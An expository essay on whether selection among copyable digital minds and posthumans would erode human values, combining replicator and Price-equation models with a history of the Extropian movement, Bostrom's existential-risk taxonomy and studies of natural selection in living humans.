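# Transhumanism and the future of human evolution: would selection favour minds unlike ours?

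## How does selection change a population of minds?

Transhumanism is the view that people may, and probably should, use technology to move past the limits of the human body and brain. Transhumanists have long expected this to produce posthumans, descendants or creations of humans whose capacities differ greatly from those of any present human. A posthuman could be a person with a heavily edited genome, a wholly artificial mind, or an upload, which is a working computer emulation of a particular human brain. Nobody has yet made an upload, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) outlines how it might be done in *The Future of Human Evolution*. A laboratory would freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices. Software would then reconstruct the neurons and the strengths of their connections, and a large enough computer would run the result.

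An upload would be a file that people could copy and edit like any other. If there were many such minds, differing in what they want and how they work, and some made more copies of themselves than others, which kinds became common would depend on selection, the change in a population that results when some heritable types leave more copies or descendants than others. Nobody has to intend the outcome, which is part of what worries Bostrom. He thinks competition might come to favour minds that feel nothing, or minds that feel but never stop working.

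### The conditions for selection

Darwin presented natural selection as a struggle among organisms in a finite and risky world. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced the argument to three conditions, and a population changes while all three hold. Individuals must vary. The variants must differ in fitness, which is the rate at which a type multiplies or gains resources in a given environment. Offspring must resemble their parents, so that the difference carries over to the next generation.

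Lewontin's own wording requires fitness itself to be heritable, which is slightly too strong, because it is enough for a trait linked to fitness to be heritable. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, imagines a generation in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones. If height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many offspring anyone has.

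Lewontin notes that selection can work through any mechanism of inheritance, including cultural inheritance, so it does not require genes. It does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other, and so could a population of uploads with plenty of spare hardware. Selection can also act on variants that were deliberately designed. Godfrey-Smith allows variation to be directed as well as random, and sees no theoretical importance within biology in the distinction between natural and artificial selection. For example, selection occurs if a company edits a mind in several ways and then makes a million copies of the version that customers prefer.

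Genes are the textbook case, but cultures can meet the conditions too. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect, oppose birth control and see high fertility as a divine blessing, and Bostrom cites an average of nine births per Hutterite woman. If the children keep the faith, the belief spreads as the population grows. Firms fit less neatly because a successful firm seldom has offspring in any plain sense. Mostly it grows, or its rivals imitate it. But firms differ in their routines and keep them from year to year, and some routines win more customers and capital than others. Bostrom counts both the spread of forms of organization and the duplication of uploads as reproductive success.

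Software minds could pass on their traits with almost no random errors, because a computer can check a copy against the original before running it. Selection also requires variation, and Bostrom gives several reasons to expect it despite such accurate copying. Uploads might exchange mental modules, install new capacities or learn things, with effects that nobody could fully predict. The first people to upload would also differ from one another.

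Uploads could differ in fitness even if they all make the same number of copies. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but one type does so every day and the other every second day. The faster type doubles daily while the slower grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day, so the faster soon makes up nearly the whole population. For minds that run on computers, the time between copies may matter more than the number of copies each mind makes.

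### What fitness leaves out

Fitness always depends on the environment, so adding or removing a single ingredient can create or eliminate an advantage. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues, who supplied strands of RNA with building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying mistakes produced mutants, and some took over the mixture. When the experimenters added a chemical that hinders RNA copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original strand every 4.1 minutes. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original strands grows about 42,000-fold in an hour. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

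A fitter type need not be better by any other standard. In Bostrom's example, a pathogen that kills every mammal has proven fitter, but nobody would call the outcome good. Fitter types need not be happier either. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the rise of agriculture as a historical example. Farming drew more food from a given area of land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the people they displaced. Fitter types also need not be more complex. Whales and dolphins descend from animals with feet, which they lost once feet stopped being useful. Assadi suggests that digital minds might lose parts of themselves in the same way.

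### Two types, one slightly faster

A small model shows how quickly a difference in fitness turns into a difference in numbers. Let type A grow at a constant rate *a* and type B at a constant rate *b*, and let *x* be B's share of the whole population. The population as a whole then grows at the average rate *a*(1 − *x*) + *bx*. B's share rises in proportion to the gap between B's own rate and that average, which works out as

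d*x*/d*t* = (*b* − *a*) *x* (1 − *x*).

This is the two-type case of the replicator equation. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina, 2026) derives the general form for any number of types, and its framework covers any system with heredity, variability and selection, whatever it is made of. When the rates are constant, the ratio of B to A changes by a factor of e^((*b* − *a*)*t*) over a time *t*.

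Suppose type A makes up 99% of a population of minds and grows 4% a year, while type B makes up 1% and grows 5%, both continuously. B becomes as common as A when e^(0.01*t*) = 99, so *t* = ln(99)/0.01, or about 460 years.

| Year | B's share | A's numbers, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 | 2.7% | 55 |
| 300 | 17% | 160,000 |
| 460 | 50% | about 100 million |
| 919 | 99% | about 9 quadrillion |

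Hardly anyone would notice B for the first century. Making B rarer at the start would not help A much, because the time B takes to draw level depends on the logarithm of its starting share. If B began as one mind in a million, ten thousand times scarcer, that time would only triple, to about 1,380 years. The unit of time matters far more. If the growth rates are per day rather than per year, the types draw level after 460 days. A would then double every 17 days and B every 14, which is still slow compared with the upload population Bostrom thinks could double in days or less.

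The average growth rate of the population climbs from 4.01% towards 5% as B spreads. With constant rates, this average can never fall, and it rises at a speed equal to the variance in fitness. This is a simple version of what biologists call Fisher's fundamental theorem. The average would rise in the same way if B were harmful, so the increase is not evidence of progress.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that each type grows independently of the other, and Bratus and colleagues work through two alternatives. In the first, a type multiplies faster the more common it already is, as might happen if minds of one design worked best with others of the same design. The type with the largest product of growth coefficient and starting share then wins. With coefficients of 4 and 5 and the shares above, A wins easily (3.96 against 0.05) and B dies out. In the second, the hypercycle, each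 type can reproduce only with the help of another in a closed loop, and every type persists. A slightly faster kind of mind is therefore sure to take over only if it does not depend on the others and they gain no advantage from already being common. We don't know whether uploads would meet these conditions, because there are none to observe.

### Two senses of "outcompeted"

In the table, A does very well by one measure and very badly by another. Bostrom separates the two. He considers competition between eudaimonic agents, which are conscious and spend resources on things worth having for their own sake, and fitness maximizers, which spend everything on their own multiplication or growth. The eudaimonic agents could be "outcompeted" in two senses. In the first, the fitness maximizers gradually take over their resources until the eudaimonic agents die out. In the second, the eudaimonic agents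 survive indefinitely, perhaps without falling in number, but their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps shrinking.

Type A in the table is outcompeted only in the second sense. But no population can multiply nine quadrillion times on a fixed stock of matter and energy. Suppose the total stays at ten billion minds and B keeps its one-point advantage. The shares follow the same path, because they depend only on the difference between the rates. A's numbers now fall, from 9.9 billion to five billion in year 460 and 100 million in year 919, with one individual left around year 2760. The same small advantage can therefore lead to either outcome, depending on whether the total can grow.

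Bostrom regards even the second outcome as a disaster, because the fitness maximizers would consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaimonic agents could have put to better use. But this argument does not hold while both types can expand freely, because B's growth then takes nothing from A, even though A's share falls. Bostrom grants later in the same paper that agents without eudaimonic interests could be a net benefit if they enlarged the total stock of resources by enough. The more serious worry is that A's shrinking share could eventually harm it. Bostrom doubts that eudaimonic agents could, in the long run, keep much richer and more numerous competitors from seizing their property, in which case the second outcome would turn into the first.

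### Change among agents and change within them

In the model so far, every copy of an A is an A. Real minds learn and change, and uploads could rewrite themselves. To keep track of both processes, biologists use an equation due to George Price, who came to evolutionary theory after working as a chemist, a science journalist and a computer developer. Andy Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in this form:

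Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*).

Here *z* is any measurable trait and Δ*z̄* is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Each parent's relative fitness is *w*, scaled so that the average is 1, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. The first term on the right, a covariance, is the change due to selection. It is negative when individuals with more of the trait leave fewer descendants. The second term is the change due to transmission, which is the average change within lineages, weighted by lineage size.

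Suppose half the uploads in a population spend 40% of their time on things they enjoy for their own sake and half spend 20%, so the average is 30%. The busier half make more copies, with a relative fitness of 1.1 against 0.9. The covariance is then −0.01, and selection alone would lower the average to 29%. If every copy also has two percentage points less leisure than its original, the transmission term is −0.02 and the average falls to 27%. If copies never differed from their originals, the transmission term would be zero. If *z* then records only whether an individual is of type B (1) or type A (0), the Price equation reduces to the replicator equation in discrete generations. *The Price equation program* (2018) also sets out this reduction.

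The equation is an identity, true of any change, so it cannot predict anything. Gardner reports that critics have compared it to a footballer's promise to win by scoring more goals than the other team. He replies that a child learning the game needs to be told exactly that. The equation is useful because it separates two processes that look the same from outside.

A simulation by Daniel Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, shows how similar the effects of selection and biased copying can look. He modelled 1,000 singers over 20 cultural generations, with each learner taking five teachers from the generation before, and tracked how complex and unpredictable the songs were. In one run, learners preferred teachers with simple songs and copied them faithfully on average. In another, they picked teachers at random but forgot details and filled the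 gaps with something more obvious. In the third, they preferred teachers with the most complex songs but again simplified what they heard. The songs became simpler along nearly identical curves in all three runs, even though selection favoured complexity in the third.

Nettle concludes that culture is a system of inheritance only metaphorically or as an idealization. Genes are copied so faithfully, and mutation is so indifferent to function, that transmission itself usually changes the average of a trait by about zero, so a steady trend implies selection. Human learners change what they learn in consistent directions, which can produce a trend without selection. Uploads would be copied at least as faithfully as DNA, but each copy would then learn and edit itself over its working life.

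Human values could therefore disappear because the minds that hold them leave fewer copies, or because those minds keep multiplying while their values change. The transmission term covers the second case. It includes both value drift, which is a change in values that an agent or lineage did not choose and would not have endorsed, and changes that an agent makes on purpose. Competition can also cause such changes. An upload that gives up its hobbies to keep pace with its rivals has changed within its own lineage. Bostrom mentions this as one way eudaimonic agents might survive a struggle and still lose what made them eudaimonic.

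Checking each upload against its original would remove copying errors, and an upload might also appoint a trusted copy of itself to reverse edits that went wrong. Neither safeguard changes the covariance between traits and fitness. If a few of the first uploads already care about little except multiplying, faithful copying preserves that preference too. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that some people alive now would make many copies of themselves, and give up leisure, if it raised their fitness.

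## What did transhumanists expect evolution to do with humanity?

Bostrom's worry that competition could favour minds without feeling or leisure came late. Writers had been predicting since the 1860s that humans would evolve into something else or be replaced by it, and the transhumanists of the 1990s mostly looked forward to the change. Many of them trusted evolution for the same reasons they trusted markets.

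### Before 1988

In early predictions, some writers expected blind selection to change humanity, others expected deliberate design to do so, and a few thought evolution was heading toward a particular end.

Samuel Butler, an Englishman running a sheep farm in New Zealand, applied Darwin's theory to machines in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. In a newspaper letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, he described machines as a new kind of life that people were improving from one generation to the next. He expected machines to eventually rule humans and keep them as people keep horses and dogs. He ended the letter by urging people, probably half in jest, to destroy every machine.

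H. G. Wells, who had studied biology under Darwin's ally T. H. Huxley, imagined what might happen once life became so easy that strength and intelligence no longer gave people an advantage. In *The Time Machine* (1895), humanity has split into two species by the year 802,701. The Eloi, who descend from the leisured class, have grown small, feeble and dim. The Morlocks, who descend from workers driven underground, tend the Eloi and eat them. Wells presents this outcome, which nobody in the story chose, as a warning.

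In the 1920s the emphasis moved to design. Bostrom credits the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane's essay *Daedalus* (1923) with setting off a chain of speculation about the future (*A History of Transhumanist Thought*, 2005). Haldane expected people to use genetics to become taller, healthier and cleverer, and to grow babies in artificial wombs. He welcomed this, though he thought people would at first see every biological invention as a perversion. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal went further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), imagining colonies in space and people who had replaced most of their bodies with machinery. He also favoured these changes but suspected that humanity might divide into those who changed and those who refused.

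Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen human species over about two billion years. Some arise by natural selection, and earlier species design others. The Third Men build enormous brains, the Fourth Men, which turn on their makers and later design a fifth species with proper bodies. On Neptune, the descendants of humans degenerate into animals before intelligence evolves again. Stapledon clearly admires several of these species more than his own, but he doesn't present the series as steady progress.

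State attempts to improve humanity were brutal. Bostrom notes that American authorities forcibly sterilized some 64,000 people under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963, and that the Nazis murdered millions of people they regarded as inferior. He says that after the war many optimists distrusted collective plans for a better humanity and put their hopes in science and technology instead. This history helps explain why the next generation of transhumanists was so hostile to planners.

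T. H. Huxley's grandson Julian, a biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, still wanted humanity to direct its own evolution. In *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957) he proposed the name "transhumanism" for the belief that the whole species could transcend itself. But he had in mind "man remaining man" with new possibilities, not alien successors. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed evolution was already heading for a joyful end, the Omega Point, at which minds would unite with one another and with God. Bostrom says few transhumanists have taken up this idea of destiny.

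### The Extropians

In the late summer of 1988, two graduate students, Max More and Tom Morrow, published 50 copies of a new magazine, *Extropy*. They meant the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. More had changed his surname from O'Connor to remind himself to keep improving. Bostrom dates their Extropy Institute to 1992, and More later recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter that they started it with no money. In *The Extropian Creed* (2000), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel dates the mailing list to 1991 and the first conference to 1994. The magazine had several thousand subscribers by the time it moved to the web in 1997.

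The Observer (1995) described the members, packed into an apartment in Culver City, California, as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. Bostrom remembers the list's more thoughtful regulars as including the economist Robin Hanson, the software designer Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko, Hal Finney and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to build an AI that could improve its own code, was a younger member. Goertzel also associates the movement with the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eric Drexler, who popularized the idea of building machines atom by atom.

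The Extropians mailing list was large, argumentative and partly private. New members could read it free for 30 days and then had to pay an annual fee. The fee amused Goertzel, who admired its consistency but left the list. The archives from before mid-1996 were closed. In *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)*, a post of August 1996, More responds to a complaint by Eugene Leitl, another member, that hardly anyone discussed technology any more. More replied that topics came and went, and that the Extropians had far fewer nasty fights than a rival transhumanist list. *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, puts the surviving record at about 130,000 messages, or 256,000 with a later archive. Bostrom calls the quality varied, "putting it mildly", but thinks the best discussions were well ahead of anything in print.

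### Evolution in the Extropian Principles

More wrote the movement's manifesto, *The Extropian Principles*, and posted version 2.6 to the list in July 1996 (More, 1996). *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) changes much of it.

| | Version 2.6 (1996) | Version 3.0 (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology, Spontaneous Order | Perpetual Progress, Self-Transformation, Practical Optimism, Intelligent Technology, Open Society, Self-Direction, Rational Thinking |
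| What extropy measures | Intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, growth | Intelligence, information, order, vitality, capacity for improvement |
| Preferred society | A free market with dispersed power, towards which people are "evolving away" from democracy | Any open society with the rule of law and freedom to leave |
| Role of evolution in society | An example of spontaneous order, like the market | A pattern for testing ideas and institutions |
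| Direction of evolution | "ever higher forms" | "ever better forms" |

Both versions describe an ascent from mindless matter to life, then to larger brains, and then to conscious learning. Humans then speed up the process by applying science to their own condition, and More wants Extropians to "sustain and quicken" it. He uses "evolution" to include redesigning one's own body and mind, so he is not asking people to let nature take its course. In the terms of the Price equation, he expects most of the change to happen within lineages, by choice, and says little about which lineages would leave the most copies.

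In the 1996 version, More also listed evolution as an example of spontaneous order, which is order that arises without anyone planning it, alongside ecosystems, brains, the spread of ideas and market-like systems for sharing out computer time. By 1998 he had dropped biological evolution from the part about society. He still wanted better ideas to emerge by "creation, mutation, and critical selection", with people doing the selecting through criticism. He also wrote more bluntly about what evolution had left in people, including urges towards hostility and domination that he thought Extropians should try to rise above.

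*The Subculture*, a draft book chapter on the transhumanist movement, quotes Max More's prediction that people will "outgrow our current interests, bodies, minds, and forms of social organization". This would not count as value drift if people chose each step and approved of the result. But someone who has gradually adapted to competition may also approve of the result, so approval afterwards is weak evidence that people chose the change freely.

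### Trusting markets and evolution together

More's case for markets was that no group of experts could understand an economy well enough to run it, and that prices carried more information than any organization could collect. He thought it was better to let people try many arrangements at once and keep the ones that worked. Biological evolution looked like an example of the same method, since it had produced eyes and brains without a designer.

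Krieger, Forste and colleagues applied this to politics in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*. They define evolution as variation, whether random or designed, plus the elimination of variants that don't work. They say conservatives dislike variation in cultures, sexual identities and ideas, while liberals in the modern sense dislike selection because they demand equal outcomes and won't let any person or idea fail. Extropians, they say, accept both, because without selection there would be stagnation.

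The phrase "any person or idea" covers two very different kinds of failure, because people can take up another idea when one fails, but a person who fails may have no second chance. The definition also assumes an agreed test of what works, although even a deadly pathogen can be fit in the evolutionary sense.

Markets come closer to a test that people would accept. A firm survives by selling what customers will pay for, so the wants of customers with money shape the result. This is less reassuring if minds can copy themselves, because the customers are then under selection too, and the market increasingly serves whichever minds have multiplied most. It could serve its customers perfectly even if they wanted nothing that people now care about.

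Extropians also assumed rules that don't exist in nature. Max More ruled out coercion even for the good of the whole, and in 1998 he accepted rigid hierarchies only where members were free to leave. Under those rules, posthumans who fall behind still keep their property. But somebody has to enforce the rules against parties that may be far richer and cleverer, and More wanted power to be widely dispersed because he thought concentrated power was the greater danger.

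They were also optimistic because they expected growth. Max More denied that resources set fixed limits. He expected markets to encourage conservation and substitution, space to supply vastly more energy and materials, and long lives to make people less wasteful. If he was right, types that multiply slowly would shrink only as a share of the total, as type A did while its world kept expanding. The Extropian case for trusting selection therefore depended on secure property and continuing expansion. Bostrom later challenged the assumption that property would be secure.

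### Mind children and economies of agents

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) was one of the ten books More recommended as an introduction to Extropian thought. The title refers to intelligent machines, which Moravec regarded as humanity's offspring. They would inherit human knowledge and culture instead of human genes, and would be free of the slow pace of biological evolution. Humans could live off the machines' labour for a time. Eventually the machines would go their own way and humans, like elderly parents, would fade out. Moravec welcomed this because he thought the important part of the inheritance would survive.

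People might also join their mind children by uploading. Krieger and colleagues prefer a gradual method to copying. Tiny computers would replace the neurons of a living brain one at a time, keeping the person conscious throughout and creating no duplicate. They expected the upload to think hundreds or thousands of times faster than a biological brain. A gradual transfer might reassure someone worried about survival, but it makes no difference to selection afterwards, because the result is still software.

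Chislenko thought less about successors to individual people and more about how their minds might combine. He had escaped from the Soviet Union and led software design at Firefly, a company that recommended things to people based on other users' ratings. His friend Goertzel describes his vision of a "hypereconomy" in which artificial agents make small payments for everything. An agent that bought someone's lettuce might also buy lettuce futures and pay a second agent for advice on where to get advice. Scientists would earn money according to how much other scientists valued their papers. The common good would emerge from these ratings and payments, without a government to direct it.

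List members knew another of Chislenko's ideas as "liquid intelligence". Damien Sullivan, also on the list, compared it to the shape-shifting species in *Star Trek* whose members merge into an ocean of minds and separate as needed. Mental abilities would combine for one task and then recombine for the next. It is harder to say what selection would act on in such a world than in Moravec's, where machines are still individuals with descendants. In a liquid intelligence, a skill or a way of combining skills might be copied widely while no whole person was, so useful fragments of human minds could flourish after human minds themselves had disappeared.

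### Could anyone understand posthumans?

Members disagreed about whether it made sense to predict any of this. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. He called the event the singularity because he thought existing ways of understanding the world would fail beyond it. In September 1998 Hanson organized a debate on the list about what Vinge meant. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserve fifteen of the posts.

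Finney questioned a popular analogy, that humans could no more understand posthumans than insects can understand humans. He pointed out that insects probably understand nothing, so the comparison needs a kind of understanding that an insect could have. A butterfly's instincts amount to a crude model of the world, which includes flowers, predators and its own hunger. With this model it copes with humans fairly well by treating them as large animals to avoid, and lice and cockroaches do even better. Finney concluded that humans might predict simple things about posthumans without following their thoughts. He suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection, which Hanson was then applying to colonizing space, might be knowledge of this sort.

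It is a good argument for a modest conclusion. We can predict that kinds which copy themselves more will become more common without knowing what a posthuman thinks about. But Finney's lice and cockroaches have lived alongside people for thousands of generations, and the ones whose instincts served them badly died out. Many other species did not survive sudden contact with humans. Humans would have to get their predictions about posthumans right without that long process of correction.

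On 16 September, Vinge restated his position that if technology kept advancing for another few years, superhuman intelligence was plausible and would bring kinds of progress less understandable than those of the past. He enjoyed speculating about what lay beyond, though he admitted he had no business doing so. He thought the most likely course was a very rapid takeoff among many small, widely distributed computer systems. The next most likely was no singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software.

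Michael Lorrey replied the same day that the singularity was a horizon that would keep receding. As people enhanced themselves, they would see further ahead, and at each stage they would still think of themselves as human. Anyone who fell too far behind would find a niche or a reservation, as he put it, like less technological peoples today. Vinge answered that a horizon suggests a traveller who stays the same person. He compared the coming change to a fertilized egg growing into a child. The child contains everything the egg was, yet it would be odd to say the egg had merely improved its outlook. He also doubted that ordinary ideas of the self would survive in distributed systems whose parts were as capable as people.

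Sullivan thought that much of the change had already happened, because people already use markets, writing, money and law to form superhuman intelligences that dissolve and regroup as tasks require. Companies build Boeing 747s, for example, though nobody fully understands one. Connecting brains directly would transform individuals and perhaps abolish them. But above the level of the individual, the process would look familiar, and an economist might record only a modest rise in output even if nobody in the economy was still recognizably human.

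Hanson mainly questioned how fast change would come. He noted that growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years with no change in how fast brains worked, and that a century of faster computers had barely affected it. Yudkowsky thought such comparisons would fail once intelligence could improve itself, because progress would no longer depend on minds of a fixed quality. Hanson eventually gave up, complaining that Vinge's concept amounted to big changes after the arrival of superhumans. Yudkowsky included himself in a parody, written in the style of the King James Bible, in which the economist, the nanotechnologist and the AI designer each see the singularity in terms of their own field.

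None of this settled how humanlike posthumans would be. Vinge's doubts about the self make it hard to say what it would be like to meet a posthuman or to be one. Hanson and Finney could accept those doubts and still ask which types of posthuman would spread. But their approach depends on a stable environment and some idea of what is being copied, and Vinge's fluid systems might provide neither.

### The charge of social Darwinism

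Goertzel, who published his criticism of the movement in September 2000, shared its enthusiasm for technology but saw in it a "Social-Darwinist" vision of Silicon Valley extended without limit. Social Darwinism is the view that competition separates fit people from unfit ones and that society should let it do so.

His main example was a 1993 exchange between Moravec and the writer Mark Dery. Dery asked what intelligent robots would mean for society and the economy. Moravec called the question largely irrelevant, because the robots would leave people behind like the spent stage of a rocket. History had always been full of unhappy lives and horrible deaths, he said, and "what really matters in the long run is what's left over". Dery objected to comparing extinct reptiles with people at the bottom of society, but Moravec replied that he would make the comparison. Goertzel allows that Moravec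 was playing devil's advocate, but the remark openly states the social Darwinist position that survival determines what was worth having.

Goertzel also recalls Chislenko telling him, only partly joking, that companies should charge for air and let those who couldn't pay suffocate. Chislenko was unfailingly kind in person, so Goertzel took the remark as evidence about the creed rather than the man. Around 1995 or 1996, Goertzel proposed on the list that compassion was a universal ethical principle. He hoped for a serious discussion but got some insults and a few rebuttals in the style of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness as a virtue. He accepted that free markets might turn out to be the best help for the poor, though he doubted it. It bothered him that Extropians wrote so little about the poor.

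Max More had answered part of the charge before Goertzel made it. He identified the ideal Extropian with Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, but insisted that this figure would not plunder and would "exude benevolence". In the 1998 Principles he called benevolence a virtue, preferred trade to domination, and asked for cooperation wherever possible. He also opposed the state coercion that the eugenics programmes had depended on. Bostrom, defending transhumanism more broadly, finds it at least as close to John Stuart Mill as to Nietzsche, because it cares about individual liberty and the welfare of all sentient beings.

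These replies refute the suggestion that Extropians wanted the strong to attack the weak, but they are less reassuring for someone who has nothing to trade. More describes benevolence as a disposition to be helpful, with no obligation to sacrifice one's own interests, and he recommends it partly because others are likely to return it. That argument works between people who can help or harm each other, but an unenhanced human may have nothing that a much more capable posthuman needs. Benevolence would then bring no return, and posthumans who spent resources on it might multiply more slowly than those who didn't.

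### From trust to worry

Some members of the same circle were already asking whether dispersed competition was safe. Early in 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which they wanted to be open to all political views and more academically respectable. More thanks Bostrom for comments on version 3.0 of the Principles. In that September's debate Mitchell Porter said he had settled the main questions about the singularity by tossing a coin, and that Bostrom's "singleton thesis" was correct. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, whatever its form, whereas the movement wanted power dispersed.

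Bostrom explained why he thought one might be necessary in a paper on threats to humanity's whole future. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defines such a risk as one that could destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He sorts the risks into four groups:

- Bangs are sudden extinctions, for example through nuclear war or a badly programmed superintelligence.
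- Crunches leave humans alive but permanently unable to become posthuman.
- Shrieks produce some form of posthumanity that realizes only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- Whimpers begin with a posthuman civilization, which then evolves gradually and irreversibly until the things people value have vanished or almost vanished.

He considers only two specific whimpers significantly probable. One is conquest by aliens, which he is content to leave to later generations. The other is that evolution will erode human potential, or even core human values. He thinks this second risk deserves serious weight in long-term planning because choices made soon could start a process that nobody could later stop. He mentions a related case, a race to colonize space, which Hanson had analysed.

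An appendix to the paper sets out the argument in eleven steps, which Bostrom describes as a suggestive narrative and not a proof. It begins by answering the view that evolution tends towards more complex or more valuable life. Evolution on Earth did lead from simple replicators to humans, but creatures able to ask about their origins will always find such a history, however rarely evolution takes that course. The history is therefore poor evidence of a general tendency. This reply is sound, but it only removes a reason for optimism and doesn't provide evidence that evolution tends the other way.

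Bostrom then explains why the problem has not appeared yet. Human generations last at least about fifteen years, whereas uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly. They could also foresee which traits would succeed and adopt them without waiting for less successful minds to die out. More presents foresight as a way to escape evolution's defects, but for Bostrom it may only make competition work faster.

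The minds at risk are those Bostrom calls hobbyists, which spend some of their resources on activities that are not as productive as possible. He argues that play presumably survived in humans and other primates because it was useful to them, so its survival does not show that evolution would also favour it in posthumans. Activities useful to a posthuman may be ones that people today would not value, and may not involve consciousness at all. Bostrom developed this argument at length in 2004.

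Bostrom already doubted that property rights would keep hobbyists safe, since somebody would have to enforce them over cosmic distances. A society that taxed everyone else to protect its hobbyists would risk losing to societies that spent nothing on them. Max More had hoped that open societies would run many social experiments side by side and learn from the results. If Bostrom is right, those experiments would also compete with one another, and the winner might not be the one its members would have chosen. He concludes that only a singleton could reliably prevent this, though it could be a democratic world government with great diversity inside it.

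More would have seen a dangerous concentration of power here. Bostrom acknowledges the danger, listing a repressive global regime among the shrieks and a misguided world government among the crunches. They disagree partly about which failure would be harder to reverse and partly about how people learn. More relied on experiment and correction, whereas Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work for existential risks because nobody gets a second attempt. He adds that markets may supply too little protection, since everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. This is a strong objection to relying on markets against sudden extinction. It is weaker against a slow whimper, which people would have time to notice, though that would help only if they could still act together.

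He still supported transhumanism. His definition of existential catastrophe included a permanent failure to become posthuman, and he thought that superintelligence, though dangerous, could reduce other risks. The paper also drew on the Extropian circle. Hanson commented on it, and its references include the 1998 debate and Yudkowsky's early work on making AI friendly.

Bostrom was at Yale when the paper appeared. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which made such risks an academic subject. Sandberg joined him there. The university closed the institute in 2024. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that began in 2006 with the institute's support, and Yudkowsky's posts became the foundation of LessWrong in 2009. *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) traces the rationalist movement, effective altruism and much current thinking about AI back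 to the Extropian list.

The change is clearest in Yudkowsky. In 1998 he told the list that he believed in the singularity because he thought he could bring it about himself, with the help of a Manhattan Project. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a more recent debate between Yudkowsky, More, Sandberg and the artist Natasha Vita-More, who is married to More. By then Yudkowsky regarded advanced AI as a major existential risk, while other participants stressed the risk of failing to build it.

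## Is natural selection still changing humans?

Geneticists can measure natural selection in living people, and they have found it in every population they have studied closely. It is slow, and over the last century other changes have had much larger effects.

Bostrom describes humans as being in evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that their inherited dispositions no longer maximize fitness because the environment has changed faster than those dispositions have. People who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs whenever they could, but hardly anyone does. People want sex, status and children to bring up, and for most of history pursuing those things produced plenty of descendants. Contraception lets people have sex without children, and status now often depends on a long education and a career, which take up the years when having children is easiest.

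If technology and society stayed as they are, Bostrom expects that inherited dispositions would adapt to them. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control. *The Future of Humanity*, a later essay of his, adds a possible aversion to extended education. Cultural change might raise fertility sooner than genetic change. Bostrom notes that the Hutterites, with nine children per woman, have kept growing even though many leave the sect. A couple with nine children needs only two of them, or 22%, to stay for the group to hold its numbers. But the nine-child figure comes from sources dated 1953 and 1985, and Hutterite families have become much smaller since. In Bostrom's less extreme examples, Roman Catholic women had about 20% higher fitness than women of other religions, and university-educated women had 35% lower fitness than women with less than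 seven years of schooling.

### Measurements in living people

Until recently, selection worked largely through the deaths of children and young adults. In rich countries nearly all children now survive, so fitness depends mainly on how many children people have and how early they have them.

Recent measurements of selection mostly use polygenic scores. Researchers compare the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how strongly each of many common variants is associated with a trait. A person's score is the sum of these estimates for the variants they carry. If people with high scores have fewer children than average, the average score should fall in the next generation. The expected change is the covariance between the score and relative fitness, which is the selection term in the Price equation.

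The economist Beauchamp, in *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (2016), applied this method to Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. He used data from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running national survey, and tested genetic scores for seven traits, including height, cholesterol and schizophrenia. The clearest result was that selection favoured variants associated with less schooling, at a rate equal to about 1.5 months of education per generation. He warned against projecting this beyond a single generation.

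Iceland has better data, because its genealogical records cover almost everyone and the company deCODE genetics has genotyped much of the population. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. A woman whose genetic score for education was one standard deviation above average had 0.084 fewer children, and a man 0.054 fewer. The main difference was that high scorers started having children later. The link between score and family size disappears if the children born to mothers aged 21 or under and fathers aged 22 or under are left out.

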